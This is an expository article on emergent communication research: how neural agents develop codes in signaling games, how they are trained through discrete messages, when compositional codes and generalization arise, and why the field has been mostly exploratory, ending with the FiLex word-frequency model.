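# Emergent Communication Between Neural Agents: Why the Research Has Been Exploratory and What Systematic Work Requires

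## How neural agents develop a shared language

Emergent communication, or emergent language, is the study of codes that neural networks develop on their own when they must exchange messages to solve a task. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many thousands of small steps to improve performance. Researchers in this field call the networks agents. The agents can pass symbols to one another, but the symbols have no meaning or rules of use until the agents have interacted for a while. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) call the communication emergent in this sense in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

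Researchers study emergent communication for two reasons. Linguists and cognitive scientists want to know how human language began, but its intermediate stages left no record. Experiments in which volunteers invent small languages help, but Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* that such experiments cannot reproduce large populations or evolutionary timescales. Simulations might reproduce both. Machine-learning researchers want networks that can describe messy input, such as an image, with a few discrete symbols that combine in many ways. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) argue in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* that watching networks invent such symbols may show how to build networks with this ability.

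### One round of a signaling game

Most experiments use a signaling game, in which one agent, the sender, sees an object and another, the receiver, has to identify or rebuild it from the sender's message. For example, a simple game might have a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square as its objects. Each message is two letters long and uses only the letters a and b, so the possible messages are aa, ab, ba and bb.

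Suppose the game draws the red square. The sender receives it as a row of four numbers, 1 0 0 1, in which the first two places stand for red and blue and the last two for circle and square. (Experiments that use photographs need an image-processing network in front of the sender.) The sender converts the row into an internal list of numbers and uses that list to compute a probability for each letter, say 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. It draws a letter at random with those probabilities. Suppose it draws b. That letter goes back into the network, which computes new probabilities for the second position and draws again. If it draws a this time, the finished message is ba.

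The receiver reads the message one letter at a time and keeps a running summary, which is again a list of numbers. In the version from *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), the receiver also converts each candidate object into a list of numbers, scores how well each object matches the summary, and uses the scores to choose one. If it chooses the red square, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

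The feedback changes each network separately. In many experiments the receiver is shown the right answer after the round, and its weights shift so that ba makes the red square a little more probable next time, whether or not it guessed correctly. The sender usually gets only the reward, and after a success its weights shift so that the red square produces ba a little more often. At first the receiver can only guess, but a lucky guess slightly strengthens the link between ba and the red square in both networks, and over enough rounds that link can become a convention. A run with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) may well settle on a different convention.

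The two main variants differ in the receiver's task. In a discrimination game, the receiver sees the target object among other objects, called distractors, and has to pick it out. In a reconstruction game, it sees only the message and has to rebuild the object attribute by attribute, first the color and then the shape.

The type of game changes how much the sender has to convey. A sender might write aa for anything blue and bb for anything red. In a discrimination game with one distractor, drawn at random from the other three objects, the distractor has the other color two times in three, so color is enough to identify the target. Otherwise the receiver guesses and is right half the time, so the pair succeeds in five rounds out of six. In the reconstruction game, the same code lets the receiver get the whole object right only half the time. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which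 reconstruction games also produced languages that carried more information about the objects.

Agents can also succeed at the discrimination game without learning to name objects. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which agents trained on pairs of photographs, covering about 500 kinds of object, communicated nearly as well about blobs of random noise. Their symbols therefore did not mean "dog" or "car", and probably compared some shallow visual property of the two pictures. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) uses reconstruction instead, partly because the number and distribution of distractors in a discrimination game affect the language that emerges. In the usual form of the reconstruction game, however, the experimenter has to list the attributes in advance. Photographs come with no such list, so work on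 realistic images tends to use discrimination.

### Training through discrete messages

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work directly when the sender has to choose between letters, because a tiny change in its weights either leaves the letter the same or switches it to another. The message can't change slightly, so the program can't calculate how a slight change in it would affect the receiver's error. Training is much easier if the agents exchange continuous numbers instead, as they did in one of the systems Jakob Foerster and colleagues presented in 2016. But Lazaridou and Baroni object that a continuous channel gives each agent access to the other's internal states and in effect turns the pair into one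 large network. Almost all the studies that Bailey and colleagues survey keep the symbols discrete and use one of two workarounds.

In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the sender draws a message $m$ for object $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is its weights. After the round, the weights move in the direction $R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$. A reward $R$ of 1 makes the message more likely for that object, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Only the message and the score pass between the agents, which seems about right for a model of separate individuals. Learning is noisy because a failed round does not reveal whether the first letter, the second letter or the receiver was at fault. Researchers usually subtract the average reward from $R$, so that worse-than-average rounds make a message less likely, and add a bonus for keeping the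 choice of letters varied. Even with these changes, the method can fall short in large games. Bailey and colleagues cite a discrimination game with over 1,000 distractors in which agents reached 76% on new objects with a plain method of this family and more than 98% after the researchers added a standard stabilizing penalty.

The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the sender's choice of a single letter with a continuous approximation. The sender adds random noise to its score for each letter, then blends the letters in proportions that heavily favor the highest-scoring one. The result is close to a single letter but still changes smoothly with the sender's weights. In the common "straight-through" form, the receiver gets a single letter, and only the backward error signal uses the blend. Learning tends to be faster because the error signal shows the direction in which the sender was wrong, not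 only that it was wrong. Rita and colleagues consider this less realistic, since the exact error travels between the agents "as if they were mentally connected". That may not matter to an engineer, but it probably should matter to a researcher studying how animals or people came to communicate.

### Twenty-four codes that work, eight that are compositional

A code in the toy world assigns one of the four messages to each of the four objects, which gives $4^4 = 256$ possible codes. Ren and colleagues sorted these into 24 codes that give every object its own message, so the receiver can always recover the object, and 232 that are ambiguous. Four of the ambiguous codes send the same message for every object.

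| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code | Ambiguous code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | aa | ba | aa |
| Red square | ba | aa | bb |
| Blue circle | ab | ab | aa |
| Red circle | bb | bb | bb |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the color (a for blue, b for red) and the second gives the shape (a for square, b for circle). A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, as in the English phrase "red square". There are exactly eight such codes, because there are two choices for which position carries the color, two ways to assign the letters to the colors, and two ways to assign them to the shapes.

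The other 16 one-to-one codes are holistic, meaning that they lack this full structure. The example in the table is still partly structured, because its second letter gives the shape. But the meaning of its first letter depends on the shape, so b means blue for squares and red for circles. In a world this small, every holistic code has this form, with one letter that reliably gives an attribute and another that can be interpreted only once that attribute is known.

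Compositional codes become very rare in larger worlds. With three colors, three shapes, three letters and messages still two letters long, there are nine objects and nine messages, which gives $9! = 362{,}880$ one-to-one codes. Of these, $2 \times 3! \times 3! = 72$ are compositional, because there are two choices for which position encodes color, six ways to assign letters to colors and six ways to assign letters to shapes. The share of compositional codes therefore falls from one in three to one in 5,040.

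The reward does not favor the 72 compositional codes. If the agents train on all nine objects, every one-to-one code earns a perfect score, so a pair that settles on a holistic code gains nothing by changing it. The chance of a compositional code is not simply 1 in 5,040, because networks do not pick codes uniformly at random. Ren and colleagues found that both sender and receiver learn a compositional code faster than a scrambled one, which raises the odds somewhat, but often not enough to matter. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2017 experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues in which agents reached the intuitive code, one symbol per attribute value, only when the researchers severely limited the set of symbols and also removed one agent's memory. A small alphabet matters because, with nine letters, the agents in the toy world could name each object with a single letter and would never need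 to combine letters. Bailey and colleagues conclude from about ten years of studies that having fewer symbols than meanings is necessary for compositionality.

Generalization is success on combinations of attributes that the agents never saw in training, and it is the main practical reason to care which code emerges. Suppose the agents in the nine-object world train on six objects and never see the red circle, the blue square or the green triangle. They have still seen every color and every shape twice. Under a compositional code, the six training messages establish which letter means red and which means circle, and so determine the message for a red circle. Under an arbitrary one-to-one code, the three remaining messages could be matched to the three unseen objects in six ways, and training gives no reason to prefer one.

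Ren and colleagues tested whether agents could communicate about objects they had not seen in training. They used 64 objects, each defined by two attributes with eight possible values each, and held eight objects out of training. Agents trained in the ordinary way succeeded on 98.6% of training rounds but only 13.6% of rounds with the held-out objects, having memorized messages for individual objects. The researchers then restarted both agents from random weights at regular intervals, and each new sender briefly learned from its predecessor's messages before play resumed. This favors codes that a beginner can learn quickly, and success on the held-out objects rose to 84.7%. When half of all the objects were held out, success on them was 10.2% without restarts and 55.8% with restarts.

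Generalization is much easier to test than compositionality, but the two do not always go together. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found agents that generalized well with languages that scored low on several measures of compositionality, and Bailey and colleagues cite a later study in which, in some settings, a compositional code was necessary for generalization but not sufficient. Some of the mismatch may come from the measures. The most common one, topographic similarity, is based on whether similar objects get similar messages, and it gives a language a lower score for having synonyms, even though they are common in English.

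### From Lewis to 2026

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how a signal can have a meaning by convention without an earlier language in which to agree on it. He argued that the sender and receiver face a coordination problem with several equally good solutions. In most philosophical accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventions are "up to us" because nature, including human nature, does not determine them. The choice among the 24 one-to-one codes is a small example. Lewis analyzed which arrangements are stable once in place, and later work, notably by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, showed that simple evolution or trial-and-error learning can reach them without prior agreement.

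Computer simulations of whole groups followed in the 1990s. In Steels's *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995), software agents built a shared spatial vocabulary through repeated interactions. *The Talking Heads experiment* describes a much larger experiment that Steels ran between 1999 and 2001, in which agents moved over the Internet between robotic bodies in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and other cities and named what they saw. John Batali's 1998 simulation looks closest to the later neural work. Its sender network received a binary code for a simple phrase such as "you smile" and spelled it out as a string of characters, and the strings came to mirror the grammatical structure of the phrases. Agents in this period were simple and largely hand-built, each to study one question.

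Deep learning changed the scale of this research from about 2016. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues showed that two general-purpose networks, trained only on success in a communication game, could learn to communicate about realistic photographs, though each message was a single symbol. The same year Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov allowed strings of symbols, and their agents developed a layered code in which one opening symbol marked food, the next narrowed it to baked food and a third to pizza. *A Survey on Emergent Language* (2024), by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, reviewed 181 publications in a field that critics had by then described as mostly exploratory.

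Research on codes invented from scratch continues in 2026. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) simulates bee-like agents, and *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) studies populations of up to 1,000 neural agents. The population study shows that agents can succeed at the game without sharing a language, a possibility the two-agent picture leaves out. When half of the agents only sent messages and the other half only received them, the receivers learned each sender's private code, and two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol 16% of the time. When every agent took both roles, they did so 74% of the time, although the researchers had trained both populations to the same 95% success rate. A newcomer learned the most uniform languages in fewer than 5,000 rounds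 and the least uniform in about 10,000. Messages are single symbols from a vocabulary of 100, so the study does not test compositionality.

The experiments are still small compared with those in the rest of AI. Bailey and colleagues found that most of the senders in their survey have fewer than about 5.6 million weights, and many of the worlds are similar to the toy one above, with objects represented as lists of attributes. A researcher can therefore run most of these experiments on an ordinary desktop computer.

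Agents that run on pretrained language models differ in that they have already learned from human text and normally communicate in it. For example, a planning agent writes out a plan, and a critic replies in prose. Engineers mostly want to keep it that way. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), emergent codes in such systems are "typically undesirable" because people need to be able to read the messages. Some newer methods do abandon text. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews 18 methods by which one language model passes its internal numerical states directly to another, which can save computation but produces messages that people cannot read. This resembles the continuous channel of 2016 more than a signaling game, since no new set of symbols arises.

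Some researchers have language models play signaling games, as in *From Signals to Structure* (2026), but these models already know a compositional language. Bailey and colleagues consider this the main reason to keep training small networks from scratch. A model trained on billions of compositional sentences can use compositional structure very well, so it is poorly suited to studying the pressures that produce such structure.

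## Why most studies have been exploratory

Most of the experiments described so far were run to see what happens when agents play a particular game. *Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) calls this kind of work exploratory. It tries new approaches and problems to build basic knowledge of something unfamiliar, rather than pursuing an established goal. Systematic research keeps to an established problem and measures how much it improves on earlier work. The 2017 experiment in which two networks first learned to communicate about photographs was exploratory because nobody had yet established the problem. A systematic follow-up would keep the same photographs, number of distractors and message length, change the training method, and report how much better the agents did.

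Boldt and Mortensen compare this distinction to Thomas Kuhn's 1962 distinction between pre-paradigmatic and normal science. On Kuhn's account, researchers in a science without a paradigm disagree about which problems and methods matter, and each tends to start again from the foundations. In normal science, they share a framework and work on puzzles within it. Boldt and Mortensen extend this idea to engineering. They think exploration suits a new field and the frontier of an old one, but they worry about a field that never moves beyond it, because progress is visible only when researchers compare two approaches to the same problem.

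They then judged how often the usual elements of systematic research appeared in the literature.

| Element | What it is | What they found in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A statement that an experiment can show to be true or false | In roughly half of recent papers |
| Theoretical model | A few explicit assumptions from which predictions follow | Occasional |
| Theory | The claim that such a model describes the real system, tested and revised over time | None |
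| Problem definition | A clear statement of the task and its constraints | Occasional |
| Evaluation metric | A score that says which of two solutions is better | Occasional |
| Standardization | Common problems, data and methods | Mostly absent, apart from some shared software |
| Benchmark | A fixed task, dataset and score on which different systems compete | None |

The entry for hypotheses is an impression, not a count, and it includes hypotheses based only on intuition. The "occasional" entries refer to real exceptions. In 2021, for example, Kalesha Bullard and colleagues set a problem precise enough for others to compete on. Their agents train through self-play and then have to communicate with a partner they have never met, using symbols that differ in cost. The agents are scored on how often they succeed with the new partner.

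Two years later, Boldt and Mortensen sorted the contributions of 245 papers for *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024). The most common kind, which appeared 116 times, was a demonstrated relationship between one variable in the environment and one in the language. A researcher might double the size of the alphabet, for example, and see whether messages become more compositional. The next category, contributions related to compositionality, appeared 46 times. Studies of single relationships produce real findings, but those findings don't give the field a shared goal. Ten settings to vary and ten properties to measure already make 100 pairs to study, before anyone varies two settings at once. The count is better evidence that the field lacks a shared goal than that it fails to test predictions, because a study of one relationship can still test a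 precise prediction.

### A field without a given problem

Researchers in emergent communication have to invent the world, the agents, the channel and the reward, and they have nothing outside the experiment to check the resulting language against. Machine translation, by contrast, had a clear problem from the start. People wanted English sentences in French, and human translations showed what a good answer looked like. In emergent communication, a compositional code and a holistic one can earn the same reward, so which is better depends on what someone wants the language for. Boldt and Mortensen consider the field unique within machine learning for this open-endedness.

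Even the word "emergent" has no agreed definition. Researchers can push agents hard toward a compositional code by limiting the alphabet, erasing an agent's memory and restarting the networks at intervals. At some point the code becomes more the researcher's design than the agents' invention, but nobody has said exactly where that point is. Boldt and Mortensen leave this question to philosophers.

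Without a common goal, researchers tend to study one property at a time. The 2024 review found no paper with the explicit goal of recreating human language as a whole, although many addressed some part of it. Studying the parts separately keeps each experiment manageable, but the parts may interact. Ren and colleagues, for example, found that restarting the agents at intervals makes their code more compositional, and studies with mathematical models and human volunteers suggest the same. Yet studies of compositionality often keep the same agents throughout, and in some of them researchers attribute compositionality to the size of the networks or to the way the agents perceive objects. Boldt and Mortensen argue that the turnover of learners could outweigh such influences. The results may still be right, but nobody knows whether they would hold in a population where learners come and go.

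### One experiment, two standards of success

Emergent-communication papers mention goals, usually in their introductions. Boldt and Mortensen sorted these goals into science, which describes and explains, and engineering, which recommends the best solution to a problem. The scientific goals are to learn how language began and changed, how its sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning fit together, and how people use and acquire it in social settings. The engineering goals are to replicate a language as expressive as a human one, produce artificial text for training language software, communicate with people, give groups of agents a robust way to coordinate, and improve the field's own techniques. Most papers addressed more basic matters, so Boldt and Mortensen illustrated each goal by citing papers that mentioned it as a motivation.

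The distinction matters because the same experiment can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. For example, Ren and colleagues held eight of 64 objects out of training, and regular restarts raised success on those eight from 13.6% to 84.7%.

Suppose first that a scientist wants to know why human languages are compositional. One proposal is that every generation has to learn the language from a limited sample, so the patterns that survive are the ones beginners can learn quickly. Each restart then stands for a new generation. Before the run, the scientist should write down what the proposal predicts, for example that the code becomes more compositional over the generations and that the gain depends on new senders learning from their predecessors' messages. The experiment succeeds if its results distinguish this proposal from its rivals. One rival is that restarts help only because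 they stop the two networks from adapting too closely to each other's quirks. Bailey and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Rita, Tallec and colleagues in which other remedies for this over-adaptation, such as randomly switching off parts of the receiver during training, also made languages more compositional, though restarts worked best. The 84.7% figure does not distinguish between the two explanations. A well-designed run in which restarts made no difference would also succeed, because it would be evidence against the proposal.

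Now suppose the researcher is an engineer who wants two machines to communicate about combinations that were not in their training. The engineer sets the 56 training objects, the message length and the number of training rounds, and scores a method by its success rate on the eight new objects. By that measure, the rise to 84.7% is an excellent result, whatever the reason for it. A rival method that reaches 90% with the same amount of training is better, even if nothing like it ever happened among humans. The engineer also has to count the training rounds used by restarts.

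Another difficulty for the engineer is that a programmer could write a compositional code for the 64 objects by hand and score 100%. Boldt and Mortensen similarly point out that anyone could maximize a compositionality score by building the desired language into the agents. The problem definition therefore has to state which solutions are allowed and why the agents must invent the code themselves. A good reason would be that nobody can list the relevant attributes in advance, as with photographs, but then a world built from a list of two attributes is a poor test.

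A study that only reported the two percentages would satisfy neither standard. Ren and colleagues also wrote a probabilistic model of the restarts and used it to state and test hypotheses, so their paper is among the handful that the 2024 review credits with a theoretical model. That review replaced "scientific" and "engineering" with "knowledge-driven" and "task-driven", and it notes that task-driven applications have to compete with established methods that keep improving as companies add data and computing power. This may help explain why few papers use emergent languages as artificial training text, although Boldt and Mortensen consider that probably the most promising application in the near term.

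### New games are cheap, and old ones are hard to rerun

Experiments with small networks take little compute, and researchers can make a new signaling game by changing a few details of an existing one. Boldt and Mortensen add that the publication process often treats novelty as valuable in itself, which discourages researchers from settling on common problems. They offer no data for this, but Herrmann, Lange and colleagues describe the same incentive across machine learning. Their 2024 position paper, *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, reports that reviewers often reject careful experimental work for an alleged lack of novelty, and that replication studies meet similar resistance.

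Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 31 use some form of signaling game, but the studies differ in input and training method. Eighteen of the 34 describe objects by lists of attributes, eleven use raw input such as images, and five use both. The largest group with the same form of game, kind of input and training method has only five studies, and those can still differ in alphabet, message length and network design. Boldt and Mortensen warn that even small differences in how researchers set up a problem can confound a comparison.

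Exploratory work makes conflicting results hard to explain. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel rewarded agents for favoring a small set of symbols and found that this helped compositionality. Luna and colleagues (2020) also pushed their agents toward fewer symbols, but their agents became worse at describing new combinations of shape and color. Bailey and colleagues think this is probably because Luna's penalty also shortened the messages, which left less room for structure. They cite another study in which longer messages helped compositionality and larger vocabularies generally hurt it. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing separate papers. A systematic study would test both incentives in the same game and vary the message length.

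Shared software could reduce such differences. The best-known toolkit is EGG, which Eugene Kharitonov and colleagues released in 2019 and which the 2024 review describes as the most widely used framework in the field. It lets researchers assemble common signaling games from ready-made parts. But researchers who go beyond the usual games, who account for a significant portion of the literature according to the review, commonly write their own code from scratch. A toolkit flexible enough for every new game would save them little work, so the variety of games limits how much shared tools can help, and the lack of shared tools makes it easier for games to diverge.

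Anyone who wants to build on an earlier experiment also has to get it running. Boldt and Mortensen found that this could be hard when they gathered messages from existing systems for *ELCC: The Emergent Language Corpus Collection* (2024). They report that a significant proportion of papers publish no code, though they give no figure. Some foundational work, including an influential study by Mordatch and Abbeel, had no open code. Where code existed, it often listed the other software it needed without version numbers, which can make a project hard to run after a few years. Some projects left out the hyperparameters (settings such as vocabulary size or learning rate) or the commands that had produced the published results. Boldt and Mortensen could often work these out, but only by investigation. Many systems also had no easy way to set the random seed.

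These gaps matter more here than they might elsewhere, because much of how such a system behaves depends on implementation details rather than on the design that a paper describes. A reader who has only the paper may build a different system without knowing it. The collection could include only systems with open code, so the problems its compilers met probably understate those across the field. As an example of good practice, Boldt and Mortensen single out a 2021 project by Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman that lists exact software versions, explains how to download the data and includes a script that reruns the experiments.

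The compilers also say that researchers typically devote most of their time and pages to designing, building and running the system, and only a small part to analyzing the language that comes out. The analysis covers only that one system. If reusing someone else's game takes nearly as much work as inventing one, and a new game is easier to publish, researchers have little reason to reuse an existing game.

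### Obstacles that better habits would not remove

Researchers could publish their code right away, but two other obstacles would remain. Boldt and Mortensen think these obstacles rule out theories as precise as those of physics.

The first reason is that nobody has a general theory of how neural networks learn. Researchers can't use an agent's size, its learning rate and the length of its messages to calculate which code two agents will settle on, or even how often that code will be compositional, the way a physicist can use Newton's laws to calculate where a ball will land. A precise theory of emergent language would need precise theories of neural networks and reinforcement learning, which are both complicated subjects that keep changing.

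The other obstacle affects only the scientific goals. Nobody can watch human language evolve from its beginnings or rerun the process under different conditions, so researchers cannot check their models of it against the original. Simulations can stand in for the real process, but only imperfectly.

Boldt and Mortensen compare emergent communication research to economics, which also studies behavior too complex to model exactly and cannot run full-scale experiments. They think economics is in the better position. They conclude that researchers should expect theories like those of economists, which are imprecise but still give a rational way to make progress.

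These obstacles help explain why the field has no theories, but not why it had no benchmarks. Image recognition advanced for years on a shared benchmark, ImageNet, without a general theory of why its networks worked, and Boldt and Mortensen use computer vision as their model of good engineering research. The lack of an agreed problem and the incentives that favor new games better explain the missing benchmarks.

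### The case for exploration

A young field has to explore, because nobody can test a precise prediction about something that nobody has yet described. Boldt and Mortensen argue that exploration should give way to systematic work once a field has a "critical mass of knowledge", but they give no way to recognize that point. In 2022, deep-learning research on emergent communication was about six years old. Someone who thinks the basic facts were still missing then could accept their definitions but reject their timing.

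Herrmann and colleagues make a broader case for exploratory work, covering machine learning as a whole. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis using a design, both fixed in advance. Exploratory research is open-ended and looks for patterns that can suggest hypotheses. They argue that researchers present most machine learning experiments as confirmatory when they are exploratory. The usual example is a paper that introduces a new method and shows it beating older ones. The researchers choose the datasets, know their own method best and have good reason to want it to win. In one careful comparison of methods for predicting survival times, changing the datasets, the scoring and the way of averaging could give almost any method, including a simple baseline, almost any rank.

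The two pairs of terms draw different distinctions. Boldt and Mortensen call research systematic when it keeps to an established problem and measures improvement on it, whereas Herrmann and colleagues call research confirmatory when researchers commit to a test before they see the results. A paper that raises the top score on a well-known benchmark is therefore systematic, but it may still be exploratory in Herrmann and colleagues' sense if the researchers adjusted their method until it beat the previous best. So if emergent communication research adopted the benchmark practices of the rest of machine learning, its results could become easier to compare without becoming more reliable.

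Herrmann and colleagues want more confirmatory research, especially replications and comparisons by people with no stake in which method wins. They also want more exploratory research that aims to understand a phenomenon rather than produce a new method. They say reviewers tend to expect such papers to offer a practical improvement or a mathematical theory. Much research on emergent languages looks like this kind of exploration, since researchers often study what agents do and why without trying to beat another system. By this standard it is a legitimate contribution, provided that researchers do not present patterns they found in the results as predictions.

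Herrmann and colleagues also doubt that there is a sharp line between exploratory and confirmatory research. They describe a continuum, drawing on an argument by the psychologists Dustin Fife and Joseph Rodgers (2022) that the maturity of a science limits how confirmatory its research can be. Fife and Rodgers suspect that psychology may not yet be mature enough for strictly confirmatory research, and Herrmann and colleagues think the same is true of machine learning. They also describe a four-phase scale from biostatistics, in which researchers propose a method, test it in a narrow setting, test it across a wide range of settings, and finally learn when to prefer it to the alternatives. Most findings about emergent languages seem to belong to the second phase, since they involve one game and one kind of agent. On this view, a sensible next step is to repeat a known result under varied conditions,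 which is harder than designing another game but easier than developing a full theory.

### Which complaints persist in 2026

Boldt and Mortensen wrote the diagnosis, the 2024 review and the paper on the corpus collection, but other researchers broadly see the same problems. Peters and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had many methods and metrics but still had trouble analyzing and comparing results. They proposed a common classification, partly to stop researchers from misusing established metrics. They also describe a shift in aims, from studying the origin of language toward developing communication that is useful to artificial agents. So far there is little evidence that this shift has brought in engineering's standards of success, as one might expect it to.

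Jannik Peters, that survey's lead author, repeated the criticism a year later in a plan for doctoral research, *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* (Peters, 2025). The plan lists three limitations: researchers have no standard way to evaluate languages, have done little work on how the properties of a language relate to one another and to the settings of an experiment, and rely on simple, artificial problems that do not require a humanlike language. Research proposals naturally stress the gaps they offer to fill. The second limitation need not contradict the 116 contributions that link an environment variable to a language variable, because isolated links from different games do not show how several settings work together. Peters plans to build a library of metrics first, then use it while varying the settings systematically.

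In their May 2026 survey, Bailey and colleagues repeat a 2021 warning from Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues that most studies use one sender, one receiver and objects with neatly separated attributes, which may limit how far their conclusions apply. Bailey and colleagues judge that this "remains accurate". Almost all the surveyed studies with messages longer than one symbol still use recurrent networks, which read a message symbol by symbol, although most of the rest of AI has moved to transformers. Nobody knows how many of the field's findings would hold with other networks or at larger scale. Boldt and Mortensen speculated in their 2024 review that anything close to human language would need networks with billions of weights and populations of hundreds of agents. Most senders in the 2026 survey have only a few million weights. The largest populations that Toquebiau and colleagues studied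 had hundreds of agents, but their messages were only one symbol long.

The surveys also show that researchers do not agree on what compositionality means. Some define it mainly by whether a listener can work out a message by applying known rules, and others by whether a few symbols can yield a large number of messages. Bailey and colleagues ask the field to settle on two standard measures, topographic similarity and generalization, and to improve the first so that it accounts for synonyms and free word order. Their request, after ten years of work, shows that the field still lacks the standardization that Boldt and Mortensen found missing in 2022.

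One of their findings is out of date, because the field has had a benchmark since 2024, when Boldt and Mortensen introduced XferBench. It scores an emergent language by how well training on it prepares a model to learn human language. Some recent work is systematic in their sense. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes a search for the game settings that produce the best score on an evaluation metric. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) presents a method for finding the smallest meaningful units in messages, which can be applied to languages from many kinds of game. The paper describes the lack of such general tools as a gap in the field, and it calls the way emergent languages convey meaning "a perennial question".

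Exploratory studies continue alongside this work. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that researchers have studied what agents say about the world but not who is saying it, and asks whether agents develop symbols that work like the word "I". There are no earlier results on that question to improve on. It is hard to say how much of the field is still exploratory, because the count of 245 papers dates from 2024.

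## From a research question to a model that predicts

Researchers often aim to investigate the effect of one thing on another. Boldt and Mortensen distinguish such an aim from a hypothesis, because no experimental result could show the aim to be false. Their example is from Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017), who set out in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* to analyze "the impact of changing the message dimensionality" and the effect of attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others.

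In their game, the sender sees a photograph of a mammal, and the receiver has only written descriptions of the candidates. They exchange messages made of zeros and ones for up to ten turns before the receiver picks a description. The aim about message size becomes a hypothesis if it predicts that agents with 32-digit messages will identify more mammals they never saw in training than agents with 8-digit messages, but about as many familiar ones. The hypothesis would be false if longer messages didn't help with unseen mammals, or if they helped just as much with familiar ones.

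Evtimova and colleagues did make a prediction much like this later in the same paper. They reasoned that short messages would force the agents into a code specialized for the animals in training, while longer ones would leave room for features that other animals share. Accuracy on ten unseen mammals did rise with message size, reaching 45% with 32 digits, and accuracy on the 60 familiar ones hardly changed. (An answer counted as correct if the right animal was among the receiver's top seven of 70, so guessing would score 10%.)

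"Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game" contains no prediction about attention. Attention gave no improvement on familiar mammals, but on ten kinds of insect a receiver with attention scored 27.4%, against 16.9% without it. The paper then conjectures that attention helps the receiver concentrate on the words it already knows. The insect result can't test this conjecture because the conjecture was based on it, and it came from a single pair of agents. A new hypothesis could be that attention helps most with animals whose descriptions share many words with the mammal descriptions. This could be tested on birds and fish, with several pairs of agents for each design.

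### Where hypotheses come from

Boldt and Mortensen take their account of theory-building from the philosopher Ronald Giere. It starts with a theoretical model, a system defined by a few explicit assumptions. In Mendel's model of inheritance, for example, each parent carries two copies of a factor and passes on one of them at random. Applying the model to actual plants requires a hypothesis, such as that pea color is inherited this way. This hypothesis implies that a quarter of the offspring of two hybrid plants will show the recessive color. If they do not, a researcher has to change the model or restrict the traits it covers, and then derive new predictions. Researchers cannot test a whole theory at once, so they build support for it by testing smaller predictions like this one.

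A signaling game between neural networks is also a model of a sort, since a program defines it completely. But it is far too complicated to work out by hand, so predicting its behavior requires a simpler model of the simulation.

According to Boldt and Mortensen, hypotheses in the field come from intuition, analogy with another field, or a theoretical model. The prediction about message size came from intuition, though Evtimova and colleagues gave a reason for it. As an example of analogy, Boldt and Mortensen cite a 2021 study by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, who based their expectations about color words in neural networks partly on how human languages name colors. One of the few theoretical models, by Cinjon Resnick and colleagues, predicts compositionality from the size of the network.

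The difference matters most when a prediction fails. If neural networks' color words had turned out unlike human ones, the researchers would have learned that the analogy was flawed, but any of the many differences between networks and people could have been responsible. A model has a short list of assumptions, so researchers have fewer possible causes to check.

### FiLex, a model of word frequencies

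To show how this works, Boldt and Mortensen built FiLex, a model that predicts how varied an emergent vocabulary becomes. They measure variety by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of messages that use word $i$. Four words used equally often give 2 bits, and a single word gives 0.

FiLex adapts the Chinese restaurant process, a standard probability model in which popular choices become more popular. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each joins a table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. In the simplest version, a new table counts as if one person were sitting at it, so the second customer joins the first with probability 1/2. If that happens, the third joins them with probability 2/3. If the third starts a new table instead, the fourth chooses the table of two with probability 1/2, the table of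 one with probability 1/4, and a new table with probability 1/4.

In FiLex the tables are words, and their number is fixed because a neural sender has a fixed set of symbols. The model has four parameters. There are $S$ words, each with a starting weight of $1/S$. In each of $N$ rounds, the process draws $\beta$ words at random, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then adds $\alpha/\beta$ to a word's weight for each time that word came up:

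$$w^{(n+1)} = w^{(n)} + \alpha\,\frac{x^{(n)}}{\beta}, \qquad x^{(n)} \sim \text{Multinomial}\!\left(\beta,\ \frac{w^{(n)}}{\lVert w^{(n)}\rVert_1}\right)$$

Here $w^{(n)}$ is the list of weights and $x^{(n)}$ counts how often each word came up. The final weights, divided by their sum, are the predicted word frequencies.

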